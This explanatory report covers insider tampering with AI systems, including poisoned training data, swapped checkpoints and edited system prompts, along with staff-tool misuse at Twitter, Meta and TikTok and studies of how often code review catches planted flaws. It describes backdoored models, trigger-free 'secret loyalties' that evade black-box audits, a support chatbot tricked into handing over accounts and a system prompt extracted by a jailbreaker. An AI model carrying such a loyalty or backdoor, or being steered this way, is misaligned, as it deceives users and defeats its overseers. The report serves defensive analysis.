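# Insider tampering with training data, code and deployed system prompts

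## What staff can change in an AI system and the kinds of tampering

A large language model gets most of its behavior from training. Its developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. Further training on a smaller set of chosen material turns the model into an assistant. Once the assistant is in service, settings and written instructions also affect its behavior. Employees build or supervise each of these steps, and the access they need for this work also lets them make unauthorized changes to the model's behavior.

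An insider is anyone whose job gives them legitimate access to a developer's systems, whether they are an intern, an engineer or the chief executive. A change is unauthorized if it skips the approval that the organization's own rules require, whatever the motive. In the public record, insiders have stolen from AI companies more often than they have tampered with models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on hidden flaws in AI models, lists accusations of theft against engineers at Tesla, Google and Yahoo. The only tampering case it lists is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged model training.

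### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Theft and tampering breach different properties of a system. Information security traditionally distinguishes three properties, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report with recommendations for the US government, applies them to AI. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and users' messages stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, code, weights or settings secretly or without authorization. Availability means that the system runs when people need it. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, an engineer who plants a hidden flaw breaches integrity, and an attacker who floods a data center with traffic breaches availability. Companies protect availability without being prompted because outages cost them revenue. The research organization RAND has a framework for defending confidentiality,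 but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

Much of the reporting on security at AI companies concerns who can see confidential information. AsiaOne, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. The article also covers the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Both matters concern confidentiality, and an outsider can't tell from them whether one engineer could alter a training run alone.

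Limiting who can read code and data helps protect their integrity a little. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider who cannot read the filters that screen training data will have a harder time writing examples that get past them. SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI restricting access to code and data between teams on key projects.

### From raw data to a user's answer

Changes near the raw data can take months to reach anyone and are hard to reverse, while changes near the user can take effect within hours and the company can often reverse them just as fast. Developers publish little about who has write access at each point, so the jobs named below follow the usual division of work and may not match any one company.

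Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the public web. Outsiders can add to this data by publishing pages that a crawler will collect. Staff who run the collection and cleaning can add or remove files directly. Either kind of change takes effect only at the next pre-training run, and later training may erase its effect, a limitation Banerjee notes in an earlier, shorter essay on the same subject. To be sure of undoing the change, the developer has to remove the material and train again. The evidence left behind is the stored dataset and any log the team kept of its sources and edits.

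Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers who prepare this material can alter the sample answers, the scoring or the relative weight of each score. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds to this list the practice environments for reinforcement learning, the evaluations, and the AI models that act as graders.

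Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access, although outsiders can influence the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect. A change to the data reaches users with the next model update, and OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The company can undo a change by going back to the previous model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o's responses overly flattering. The full rollback took around 24 hours.

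Filters remove spam and suspected poison from raw data before training. The engineers who maintain a filter could weaken it or swap in a worse one, and nobody would see a difference in the model until bad data arrived and a training run used it. The edit is an ordinary code change and easy to reverse, but the data it let through is harder to remove because someone must first find it in the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples from time to time and checking that the filter still catches them.

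Research engineers constantly edit the code that runs training, and an edit can affect a job as soon as the job starts or restarts. Reverting the edit takes minutes, but the computing time the job has already used is lost. Version-control software records each edit with its author and date, which leaves a good trace if the person made the edit through the repository. Someone who alters files directly on a training machine may leave much less of a trace.

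A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. People who can write to the storage where checkpoints are kept can damage one, edit it, or replace it with another model. The change takes effect when a machine next loads the file, and restoring a clean earlier copy undoes it. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits as a low priority because they leave clear marks: deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the model's prediction error jump above the logged curve. This is true of crude damage, but less clearly true of a careful edit. TechRadar, in *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had made a backdoor by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. A change that small need not produce a row of zeros or a visible jump in error. Banerjee also doubts that hurried developers always look at the records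 they keep.

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing a whole checkpoint, since that bypasses every check on the data. They propose using a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file that will no longer match if the weights differ. This works for a finished model in service, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare against. A bad checkpoint can also endanger more than the quality of answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code.

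The serving configuration is the settings and code that determine which model, prompt, tools and filters handle a request. Product and infrastructure engineers change it routinely. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for two such changes that Anthropic made to its programming assistant in 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, then reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour, and fixed it on April 10. Both changes had approval, but they show how long a small edit to the serving configuration can affect users before the company reverses it.

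The system prompt is text the operator places before a user's messages to direct the model's behavior. Editing it takes no training run and little programming, so it is the quickest way to change what a model says. During the flattery episode, OpenAI pushed a new prompt late on a Sunday and began the slower rollback of the model on Monday. Small edits can have wide effects. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that capped the length of replies. A later test showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

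Anyone with both versions of a system prompt can see what was edited, and outsiders can sometimes obtain them. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked GPT-4o into revealing its prompt and had compared it with the version in use after the rollback. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that a tampered prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already present in the weights.

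### Why a learned flaw is harder to see than a changed line of code

A line of code specifies what the machine will do, and a reviewer can compare the old line with the new one. Training data shapes behavior indirectly. Each example slightly changes many of the model's weights, and the behavior results from all these changes combined, so a reviewer can't find the flaw written down anywhere in the finished model.

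Poisoned data is also harder to find because an attacker may need very little of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant a backdoor. In a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that would be roughly three tokens in every billion. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, which is still only about three tokens in a million. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. Even if the true number were much higher, a person reading samples would be unlikely to come across a poisoned document.

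Code review is no guarantee either. Anthropic's March 26 bug got past several human and automated reviews and the company's tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. But once they suspected the code, they had a specific edit to examine. They later gave it to two versions of their AI reviewer, and the newer one caught the bug while the older one did not. OpenAI had no single edit to examine after its flattery episode, even though nobody was trying to hide anything. Its evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

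Finding a flaw in a model does not show whether someone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often acquire exploitable weaknesses from honest data, for instance by always associating cows with grass, and that these can work just like deliberate triggers. Their program also could not reliably remove all of a planted flaw. Banerjee suggests regaining some of the clarity of code by keeping a dataset that provably nobody has altered, running all of it through the finished model, and watching for misbehavior, which would expose a backdoor and its trigger. He concedes that this would be expensive, and the tester may need to know what kind of misbehavior to look for. It also would not help against poisoned data that never includes its trigger, and Banerjee and Aarne cite recent attacks that use such data.

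### Kinds of tampering, from the open to the hidden

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by purpose into model sabotage, which makes a model or its training worse, and model subversion, which makes a model serve the tamperer's ends.

The crudest sabotage is vandalism, such as wrecking files or making training runs crash repeatedly. Colleagues soon notice the damage, even if they do not know who caused it. A more patient saboteur would leave the model working but slightly less capable, or make it waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne think benchmarks would show this fairly easily. Banerjee is more doubtful in his essay, because real-world performance can fall while benchmark scores hold up, and a falling score does not reveal its cause.

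Anthropic's experience suggests that sabotage could be mistaken for ordinary faults. Its accidental changes in 2026 affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad but uneven decline, and the company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Willison (2025) quoted the company's account of an earlier episode, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025.

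Visible political bias is the least concealed form of subversion because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject, so it may well be discovered sooner than slow degradation. Banerjee and Aarne are referring to biased training data, but an insider can produce a similar result with a sentence in the system prompt. xAI acknowledged unauthorized changes of this kind to its chatbot Grok in 2025.

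A triggered backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a certain kind of code. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal it. But the tamperer has to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee expects that a backdoor triggered by all American software would probably surface in testing, while one triggered by an obscure string would stay hidden but affect only the few projects that contain it.

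The most concealed kind is a secret loyalty, a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one person or group. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a version with no trigger, in which the model works out for itself how to help its patron and avoid discovery. They judged that models of the time could not do this, but expected that to change soon. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a more limited loyalty. These models encouraged users toward extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold suitable views. Lamerton and Roger treat backdoors and loyalties as two ends of one scale, with backdoors appearing in the narrowest range of circumstances and loyalties in the widest.

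Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders "moderately likely" to attack a model's integrity. They give terrorist groups the same rating and nation-states a higher one. They describe these insiders as recruits of a foreign intelligence service, ideologues, or people with a grievance. Prosecution deters such insiders, but their legitimate access and knowledge of the monitoring gaps make a successful attack more feasible. Banerjee and Aarne warn separately about executives, who can often override controls.

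The rating is a judgment about motive and opportunity and isn't based on a probability or a count of incidents. It probably also understates how often an employee would be involved, since a foreign state that recruits an engineer falls under both headings in the scheme. The report gives little room to the routes used in the two best-known insider cases. It excludes interference with training code, as at ByteDance, though it describes such attacks as quite plausible, and it covers tampering with system prompts, as at xAI, only in the footnote.

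The scheme also leaves out the well-meaning employee who skips review, perhaps because the fix looks urgent or the approver is asleep. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US government guide to insider threats that would include this person, since it counts "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" as virtual sabotage. "Sabotage" is a harsh word for a shortcut, but the classification is useful because well-meaning and malicious employees can use the same gap in review, and outsiders usually learn the motive only from the company, if at all.

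| Kind of tampering | Purpose | Example or demonstration | Publicly confirmed insider case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Sabotage | Interference with model training at ByteDance, 2024 | Yes, by the company |
| Quietly degraded performance of a released model | Sabotage | Accidental equivalents only: the bugs and settings that Anthropic traced in 2026 | None |
| Visible political bias | Subversion | Changes to Grok's system prompt, 2025 | Yes, by the company's own account |
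| Triggered backdoor | Subversion | Laboratory "sleeper agents", whose backdoors survived safety training | None |
| Secret loyalty | Subversion | The narrow loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger trained into test models | None |
| Well-meant change without review | Neither | A 2025 edit to Grok's prompt by an employee who, xAI said, thought it would help | Yes, by the company's own account |

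Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are already happening, but their example involves an outsider. They report that Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories and so gave DeepSeek's R1 model a backdoor that switched off its safeguards. Banerjee's earlier essay gives a different account, which also involves no employee. In it, the model was Grok 4, and the large number of Pliny's posts in its training data caused the problem without anyone intending it. He adds that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories.

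The empty entries for backdoors and loyalties are weak evidence that no insider has tried to plant one, because this tampering can go undetected. When Lamerton and Roger used standard techniques to question models they had altered themselves, without naming the politician, they never detected the loyalty.

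## Staff interference with accounts and ranking at social media platforms, 2017 to 2023

Social media companies faced insider tampering several years before AI developers did. Between 2017 and 2023, cases became public at Twitter, Meta and TikTok in which people used staff tools to silence an account, take over accounts or push videos to viewers. Most of these were routine support and moderation tools that large numbers of people could access.

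### The deactivation of Donald Trump's account

On November 2, 2017, the personal Twitter account of Donald Trump, then US president, disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error by an employee, then said that a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017). The Washington Times (2017), relaying a New York Times story, reported that the worker was a contractor, not a Twitter employee.

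At the end of the month a German man named Bahtiyar Duysak told TechCrunch that he was the contractor. He had worked for about four months in Trust and Safety, which handles users' complaints about other users. Near the end of his last shift, he received a complaint about Trump's account. He started the deactivation, closed his computer and left the building, according to NHPR's *Man Who Deactivated Trump's Twitter Account* (2017). He called it a mistake and said he had never expected the account to go down. The account did not go offline until hours later, and Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account* (2017) noted that nobody had explained the delay. A few hours would have been long enough for a second person to review the request, if the process had required it.

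A former senior Twitter employee quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account* said that hundreds of people could deactivate accounts from a dashboard, with one click and no engineering skill. Twitter had discussed a two-person rule, called "two keys", for verified or high-profile accounts but apparently never built it. Another source told BuzzFeed News that a contractor with these rights could not read an account holder's private messages or post in their name.

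Duysak said he had broken no rules and had done nothing unauthorized. That may be true, but it depends on Twitter's own rules, and the company did not disclose the ones that applied to him. If they let a single moderator deactivate a president's account on his own judgment, he made a very bad decision but acted within his authority. His motive is also unclear. Comer (2020), a letter to Twitter from the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, described him as a disgruntled employee. Duysak said the opportunity had come up at random, though he added that millions of people would have acted against Trump if they could.

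Trump had about 41.9 million followers, so people noticed without an investigation that his account was gone. Twitter restored it and announced the next day that it had added safeguards, which it declined to describe. Three years later, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) reported that one of these safeguards was to greatly reduce the number of people who could access the accounts of national leaders.

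### The takeover of prominent accounts in July 2020

Outsiders carried out the best-known misuse of Twitter's staff tools. On July 15, 2020, hackers posted from the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others, promising to double any bitcoin that readers sent them. They collected more than $118,000. According to Twitter, the hackers deceived the employees involved, which makes this a different kind of case from Duysak's. But the hackers needed a working login to the support tools, which Duysak already had.

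*Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarizes the findings of the state regulator's investigation. The hackers called employees, claimed to be from Twitter's IT department, and directed them to a fake login page. When the hackers entered the stolen passwords into the real system, it sent the employees a request to confirm the login. Some employees confirmed it, which defeated the second factor of authentication. In all, four employees gave up their credentials.

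Some of the first employees the hackers fooled had no access to the account tools. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the hackers used these employees' logins to read about the company's internal processes, and so learned whom to call next. With the second set of logins, they targeted 130 accounts. They reset passwords and posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven.

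It is uncertain how many employees could have given them this access. Two former employees told Menn and colleagues that more than 1,000 people had it in early 2020, including staff at outside contractors such as Cognizant. Comer cited a Bloomberg estimate of nearly 1,500 and equated it to about 40% of Twitter's workforce. That percentage is imprecise because the 1,500 included contractors and the workforce figure of 4,000 apparently did not. Twitter declined to confirm a figure, and Comer complained that its staff could not answer basic questions about access when they briefed his committee.

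Twitter kept logs of what staff did, and the former employees said these had improved after earlier trouble, including the case of an employee whom prosecutors accused of spying for Saudi Arabia. But logs mainly help investigators after the fact. Menn and colleagues point out that logs prevent misuse only if someone reviews them constantly or attaches alarms to them. Twitter said that it limited access strictly, monitored for misuse and audited permissions regularly. But according to Cooley's summary, the New York regulator found that Twitter's access controls, identity management and security monitoring were all inadequate, and that the company had no chief information security officer at the time. The regulator also recommended a new agency to supervise the largest platforms.

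Some of the employees who received the calls were suspicious and reported them, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*, but this did not stop the attack. By the time Twitter locked the accounts, the fraudulent posts had been shown to millions of followers, and the company had to stop many uninvolved users from posting while it regained control.

Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that the most sensitive account changes should need more than one person's agreement. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, suggested requiring two people for any account with more than 10,000 followers. Such a rule might not have stopped the 2020 Twitter hackers, who had already fooled four employees and could perhaps have supplied both approvals themselves. But they would have had to fool more people with the right access,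 and each extra call would have given someone another chance to raise the alarm. The evidence for reducing the number of people with access is slightly better. The hackers took over Biden's account but not Trump's, which Twitter had restricted access to after 2017. Menn and colleagues offer the restriction as a possible explanation, though the hackers may never have tried to take over Trump's account.

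After the attack, Twitter reduced access to its tools and warned that this would slow user support. In September 2020 it described further measures: staff had to give a specific reason for opening customer data, new alerts covered suspicious logins, and employees would have to use physical security keys. TechTarget later reported that all 5,500 internal accounts had enrolled a key within a month of the switch. Security keys are a good defense against fake login pages because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. They don't stop employees from misusing their own logins, and there were hints that this happened too. Since at least 2017, people on hackers' forums had boasted about "Twitter plugs" and "Twitter reps", meaning employees who would cooperate.

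### Zatko's disclosure about Twitter's production systems

The 2020 attack was one of the main reasons Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known former hacker known as Mudge, to run its security. According to the dates in The Stack, he started in November 2020 and stayed for 14 months. His whistleblower disclosure became public in August 2022.

His most serious allegation for the purposes of this report concerned access to the production environment, the live systems that run the whole service. A change there could affect every user, whereas the support dashboard let staff act on only one account at a time. According to CNN (2022), after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Zatko worried that a sympathizer inside Twitter might try to manipulate the platform. He tried to restrict access and found that "it was impossible to protect the production environment". The disclosure alleged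 that all engineers had access and that no log recorded who had entered the environment or what they had done.

*Twitter Whistleblower Revelations Excerpts*, a private collection of extracts from the disclosure, reports that more than half of Twitter's employees had production access. The company had no staging environment (a separate copy of the service for testing changes before users see them), so engineers built and tested software on the live system, with real users' data. That may explain why Zatko could not simply withdraw people's permissions, since an engineer who lost production access would have had nowhere else to build and test software.

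Twitter disputed his account. In a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Twitter security under scrutiny after former executive turns whistleblower*, the company said it had fired him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". A dismissed executive has reasons to portray his former employer badly, so his figures deserve some caution. The New York regulator's findings are consistent with his account, but they concern the July 2020 hack, before he arrived, so they cannot confirm what he says he saw in 2021.

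Zatko's claim about missing logs also seems to conflict with what former employees said in 2020 about better logging. They could both be true, because a company can record every click in a support tool and still keep no record of what its engineers do on the servers underneath. Zatko's worry about January 6 concerned a possible event, but if he was right about the logs, Twitter would have struggled to establish afterwards whether it had happened.

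### Paid account recovery at Meta

In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year, accusing them of taking over users' accounts. Some had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022).

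The workers used an internal channel called Oops, short for Online Operations. Meta intended it to let employees request resets on behalf of friends or relatives who had forgotten a password or lost an account to a hacker. But its users included security guards at Meta's buildings, who worked for a contractor called Allied Universal. According to Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*, the guards received access as part of their onboarding. Resetting Instagram accounts had no apparent connection to their jobs.

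The channel also relied heavily on the employee's word. A reset that a guard had sold to a hacker could look much like one requested for a cousin, and the later disputes were about which kind workers had requested. Meta's lawyers accused one guard, Kendell Melbourne, of fraudulently helping others take over Instagram accounts, both before and after he lost his job in 2021. He denied fraud and said he had reset about 20 accounts for friends, family and people he trusted. An internal investigation concluded that another contractor, Reva Mandelowitz, had reset several accounts for hackers in return for thousands of dollars in bitcoin. She denied wrongdoing and said she had reset about 20 accounts for friends and family. She said a stranger had asked her for more resets and harassed her when she refused.

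The volume of requests made them harder to check. Oops handled about 50,270 tasks in 2020, or nearly 140 a day, up from 22,000 three years earlier, according to the Journal's documents as reported in TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. Meta identified the suspects through a long internal investigation led by executives, though it is unclear what prompted it. The company dismissed people, threatened at least one with a federal anti-hacking law and, according to Fox Business, told employees to stop using Oops. Allied Universal sent its guards a similar warning. Meta was also investigating former employees who had stayed in touch with current staff, since they might still get access through a colleague.

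Account recovery remained a weak point when software handled it. In June 2026 Meta confirmed that outsiders had spent months tricking its AI support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). The chatbot would reset the password on accounts that lacked two-factor authentication. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, traced the problem to a failure to verify email addresses during resets. The hackers did not need to bribe an employee, and they reached far more accounts than the two contractors, who admitted to a few dozen resets. Meta has since fixed the bug.

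### Manual boosting of videos at TikTok

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, shows videos that a ranking algorithm picks to suit each viewer. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) reported that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could override the algorithm. In a practice they called "heating", an employee selected a video, and the system placed it in people's feeds until it reached a set number of views. Forbes had spoken to six current and former employees and seen internal documents.

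Heating was company policy. TikTok used it to attract influencers and brands by raising their view counts, which made it a commercial decision and not tampering in itself. The misuse came on top. Some employees reportedly heated their own accounts or those of their spouses, against the company's rules, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. This is a harder kind of misuse to spot than a hijacked account. The legitimate use of the tool was already to favor some people's videos over others, so an employee's favor to a spouse would have had the same visible effect as a favor to a business partner. (Twitter's engineers boosted Elon Musk's posts the same year, but reportedly at his own demand.)

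Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button* noted that the internal documents put heated videos at 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok gave a far smaller figure to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* (2023), saying that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. Both figures could be right if the first counts views and the second counts separate videos, in which case a heated video would draw 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. If TikTok was counting appearances in people's feeds, the two figures are very hard to reconcile unless they cover different countries or periods.

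Viewers could not discover this themselves, because heated videos carried no label and a feed does not show why a video appears in it. The practice became public because employees talked to a reporter. TikTok replied that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve promotion in that country. That limit would be a real control if it already applied when the misuse took place, but TikTok did not make clear whether it did, and it announced no new restriction. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating would be a first step. eMarketer suggested labels like those on sponsored posts.

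### What carries over to AI systems

The weaknesses in access at social media platforms apply almost unchanged to AI developers. Editing a system prompt takes about as little technical skill as using Twitter's dashboard did, and it can affect every user of a chatbot rather than one account holder. Contractors were central to both the Trump case and the Meta case, so an AI developer that applied its controls only to its own employees would leave out people with the same powers. A tamper-evident log would expose someone who deleted an entry, but Zatko alleged that Twitter recorded no entries for production at all. Twitter did have logs on the support side, but they failed to prevent the 2020 attack.

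The lessons about detection apply much less well to AI models. Deactivating an account or resetting a password is a single event with a time, a target and a login attached to it. The owner finds out when the account stops working, and the company can reverse the action without changing anything else, as Twitter did for Trump within minutes. When a model learns a behavior from altered training data, users see no such event. They have no untampered answer to compare a slanted one with, and may well take it for the model's ordinary output.

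Heating comes closest to this because it influenced what people saw without their knowledge. But if TikTok kept the records, it could have listed every video that staff had heated and who had heated it. A developer with a biased model may have no comparable list.

The two-person rule may be more practical for AI developers' system prompts than for support requests at Twitter and Meta. The platforms handled so many requests that a second approval on each would have been expensive. A company probably edits a live system prompt far less often, so it can have a second person read each edit. A second reader would help much less with training data.

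## How often code review catches deliberately planted flaws

Most software teams use code review, in which a second person reads a change to the code before it takes effect. AI developers can review training scripts, data filters and serving configurations this way, and also system prompts if they store them alongside their code. In two experiments, between 3% and 65% of human reviewers noticed a planted flaw when nobody had told them to look for security problems. AI reviewers have recently caught most planted flaws of some kinds, though it is less clear how many false alarms they raise.

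### What a reviewer sees and looks for

A developer submits a change with a short description, and the reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, usually with some of the surrounding code. The reviewer can comment, ask for corrections or approve. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this quick process with the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s, which had more structure and safeguards. The side-by-side view covers only what is in the repository, so it leaves out datasets, settings stored elsewhere and the finished package that users install. It also does not show what the program does when it runs.

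Reviewers rarely discuss security. In *SeRe* (2026), a dataset built from real reviews, about 4% of comments concerned security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Only 9 mentioned security when asked an open question about what they focus on in review. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it.

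A person who plants a flaw, unlike one who makes an honest mistake, wants the reviewer to miss it, so they put it where it will attract little attention. They also write the description that the reviewer reads first. In many teams the author chooses the reviewer too, so a malicious author can ask someone who is busy, junior or trusting. If the reviewer does find the flaw, the author can call it a mistake and try again later.

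### Experiments with human reviewers

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

Later experiments tested why reviewers miss flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people, mostly software developers, and told them only that the study was about code review. Each participant reviewed roughly 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations. In one version, an attacker could insert database commands through an input field, a well-known flaw called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where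 it should have required a positive one, which let users gain an improper benefit. Both flaws arise because the program fails to check its input, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 participants, 41% of the total, still missed the flaw in the code they reviewed. Some had mistaken an unrelated bug for the vulnerability.

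In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for. They gave 150 participants 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of the 33 participants who received no instructions about what to look for, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 (46%) found the logging flaw and 25 (61%) found the MD5 flaw. Two other groups also worked through a security checklist, one of them using a short version tailored to this code, but neither did significantly better than the group that received only the instruction.

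The one-sentence instruction roughly tripled the chance that a reviewer found the MD5 flaw. Braz and colleagues describe the instruction's effect as eightfold, but that figure is a ratio of odds. One participant who missed the logging flaw said they had been concentrating on structure and readability, which is what most reviews are for.

These rates may not carry over to an AI developer. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and their reward was a $5 donation to charity. A company's own engineers know their code better and have more reason to care, though they review longer changes under deadlines. Perhaps more importantly, the researchers chose common flaws and did not disguise them. An insider who tried to disguise a flaw would probably get it past more reviewers than the researchers did.

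### What additional reviewers add

If each of n reviewers catches a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the rates from the 2022 experiment.

| Flaw and instruction | One reviewer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in error log, no instruction | 3% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
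| MD5, no instruction | 21% | 38% | 51% | 69% |
| Password in error log, told to look for security problems | 46% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| MD5, told to look for security problems | 61% | 85% | 94% | 99% |

On these figures, two reviewers who are looking for security problems are together about as likely to catch the MD5 flaw as eight who are not. A company that wants to catch more such flaws might therefore do better to tell its reviewers to look for security problems before it adds more reviewers.

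The formula is reasonable for reviewers drawn at random from a large and varied population, as the volunteers roughly were. Colleagues on one team are different because they learned from each other, use the same tools and share assumptions about what is safe. When participants looked for security problems but missed the MD5 flaw, the usual explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. If nobody on a team knows that MD5 is broken, adding a fifth reviewer from that team does not improve the chance of catching the flaw.

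Suppose everyone on the team misses the same 30% of planted flaws, and each reviewer catches 87% of the rest. A single reviewer still catches 61% overall, as in the last row of the table. But two reviewers catch 69% instead of 85%, three catch 70% instead of 94%, and adding more reviewers from that team cannot raise the rate above 70%. The 30% is invented, and a company could not easily measure its own figure because it knows only about the flaws that somebody eventually found.

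If a change needs only one approval and the approver is an accomplice, the chance of catching the flaw is zero, however good the other reviewers are. Having the software assign reviewers at random makes this less likely. If one of 20 possible reviewers is an accomplice, that person gets the change only 5% of the time. Random assignment also stops the author from choosing the least careful colleague.

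An insider who can pass off a discovered flaw as a mistake may get several attempts. If review has a 61% chance of catching each flaw, the chance that at least one of three separate flaws gets through is 77%. A company can reduce this risk by recording who wrote each serious flaw and investigating repeats, though it would need to avoid punishing people for ordinary mistakes.

### AI reviewers

Many teams now use AI models to review code changes, and researchers have begun to test these reviewers against deliberate attacks. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant 1,088 flaws, each with a working exploit, in maintenance work on 14 widely used open-source libraries. Three AI reviewers then examined every change without seeing the exploit and tried to repair whatever they found. When the researchers reran the exploits on the repaired code, Claude Sonnet 5 had stopped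 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%.

These rates are high, but the task was fairly narrow. All the flaws were errors in how a program handles memory, and the instructions told the reviewers to look for such errors. The closest human comparison is therefore the group that Braz and colleagues asked to look for security problems. Working exploits also gave the researchers a clear test of success.

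Detection was lower in *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026). The team built 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, most of them web software, and ran three review tools as their makers supply them. A review counted as a detection only if it identified what the attack made possible. When each attack was contained in a single change, the tools detected between 42% and 79%, depending on the tool and the model behind it. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56%, 61% or 67%, depending on the tool that ran it. The models were mostly smaller or older than those in *CyberDual*, and the flaws were of different kinds, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the models. Both teams found that AI reviewers miss more planted flaws when the flaws resemble legitimate work or arrive among a lot of it.

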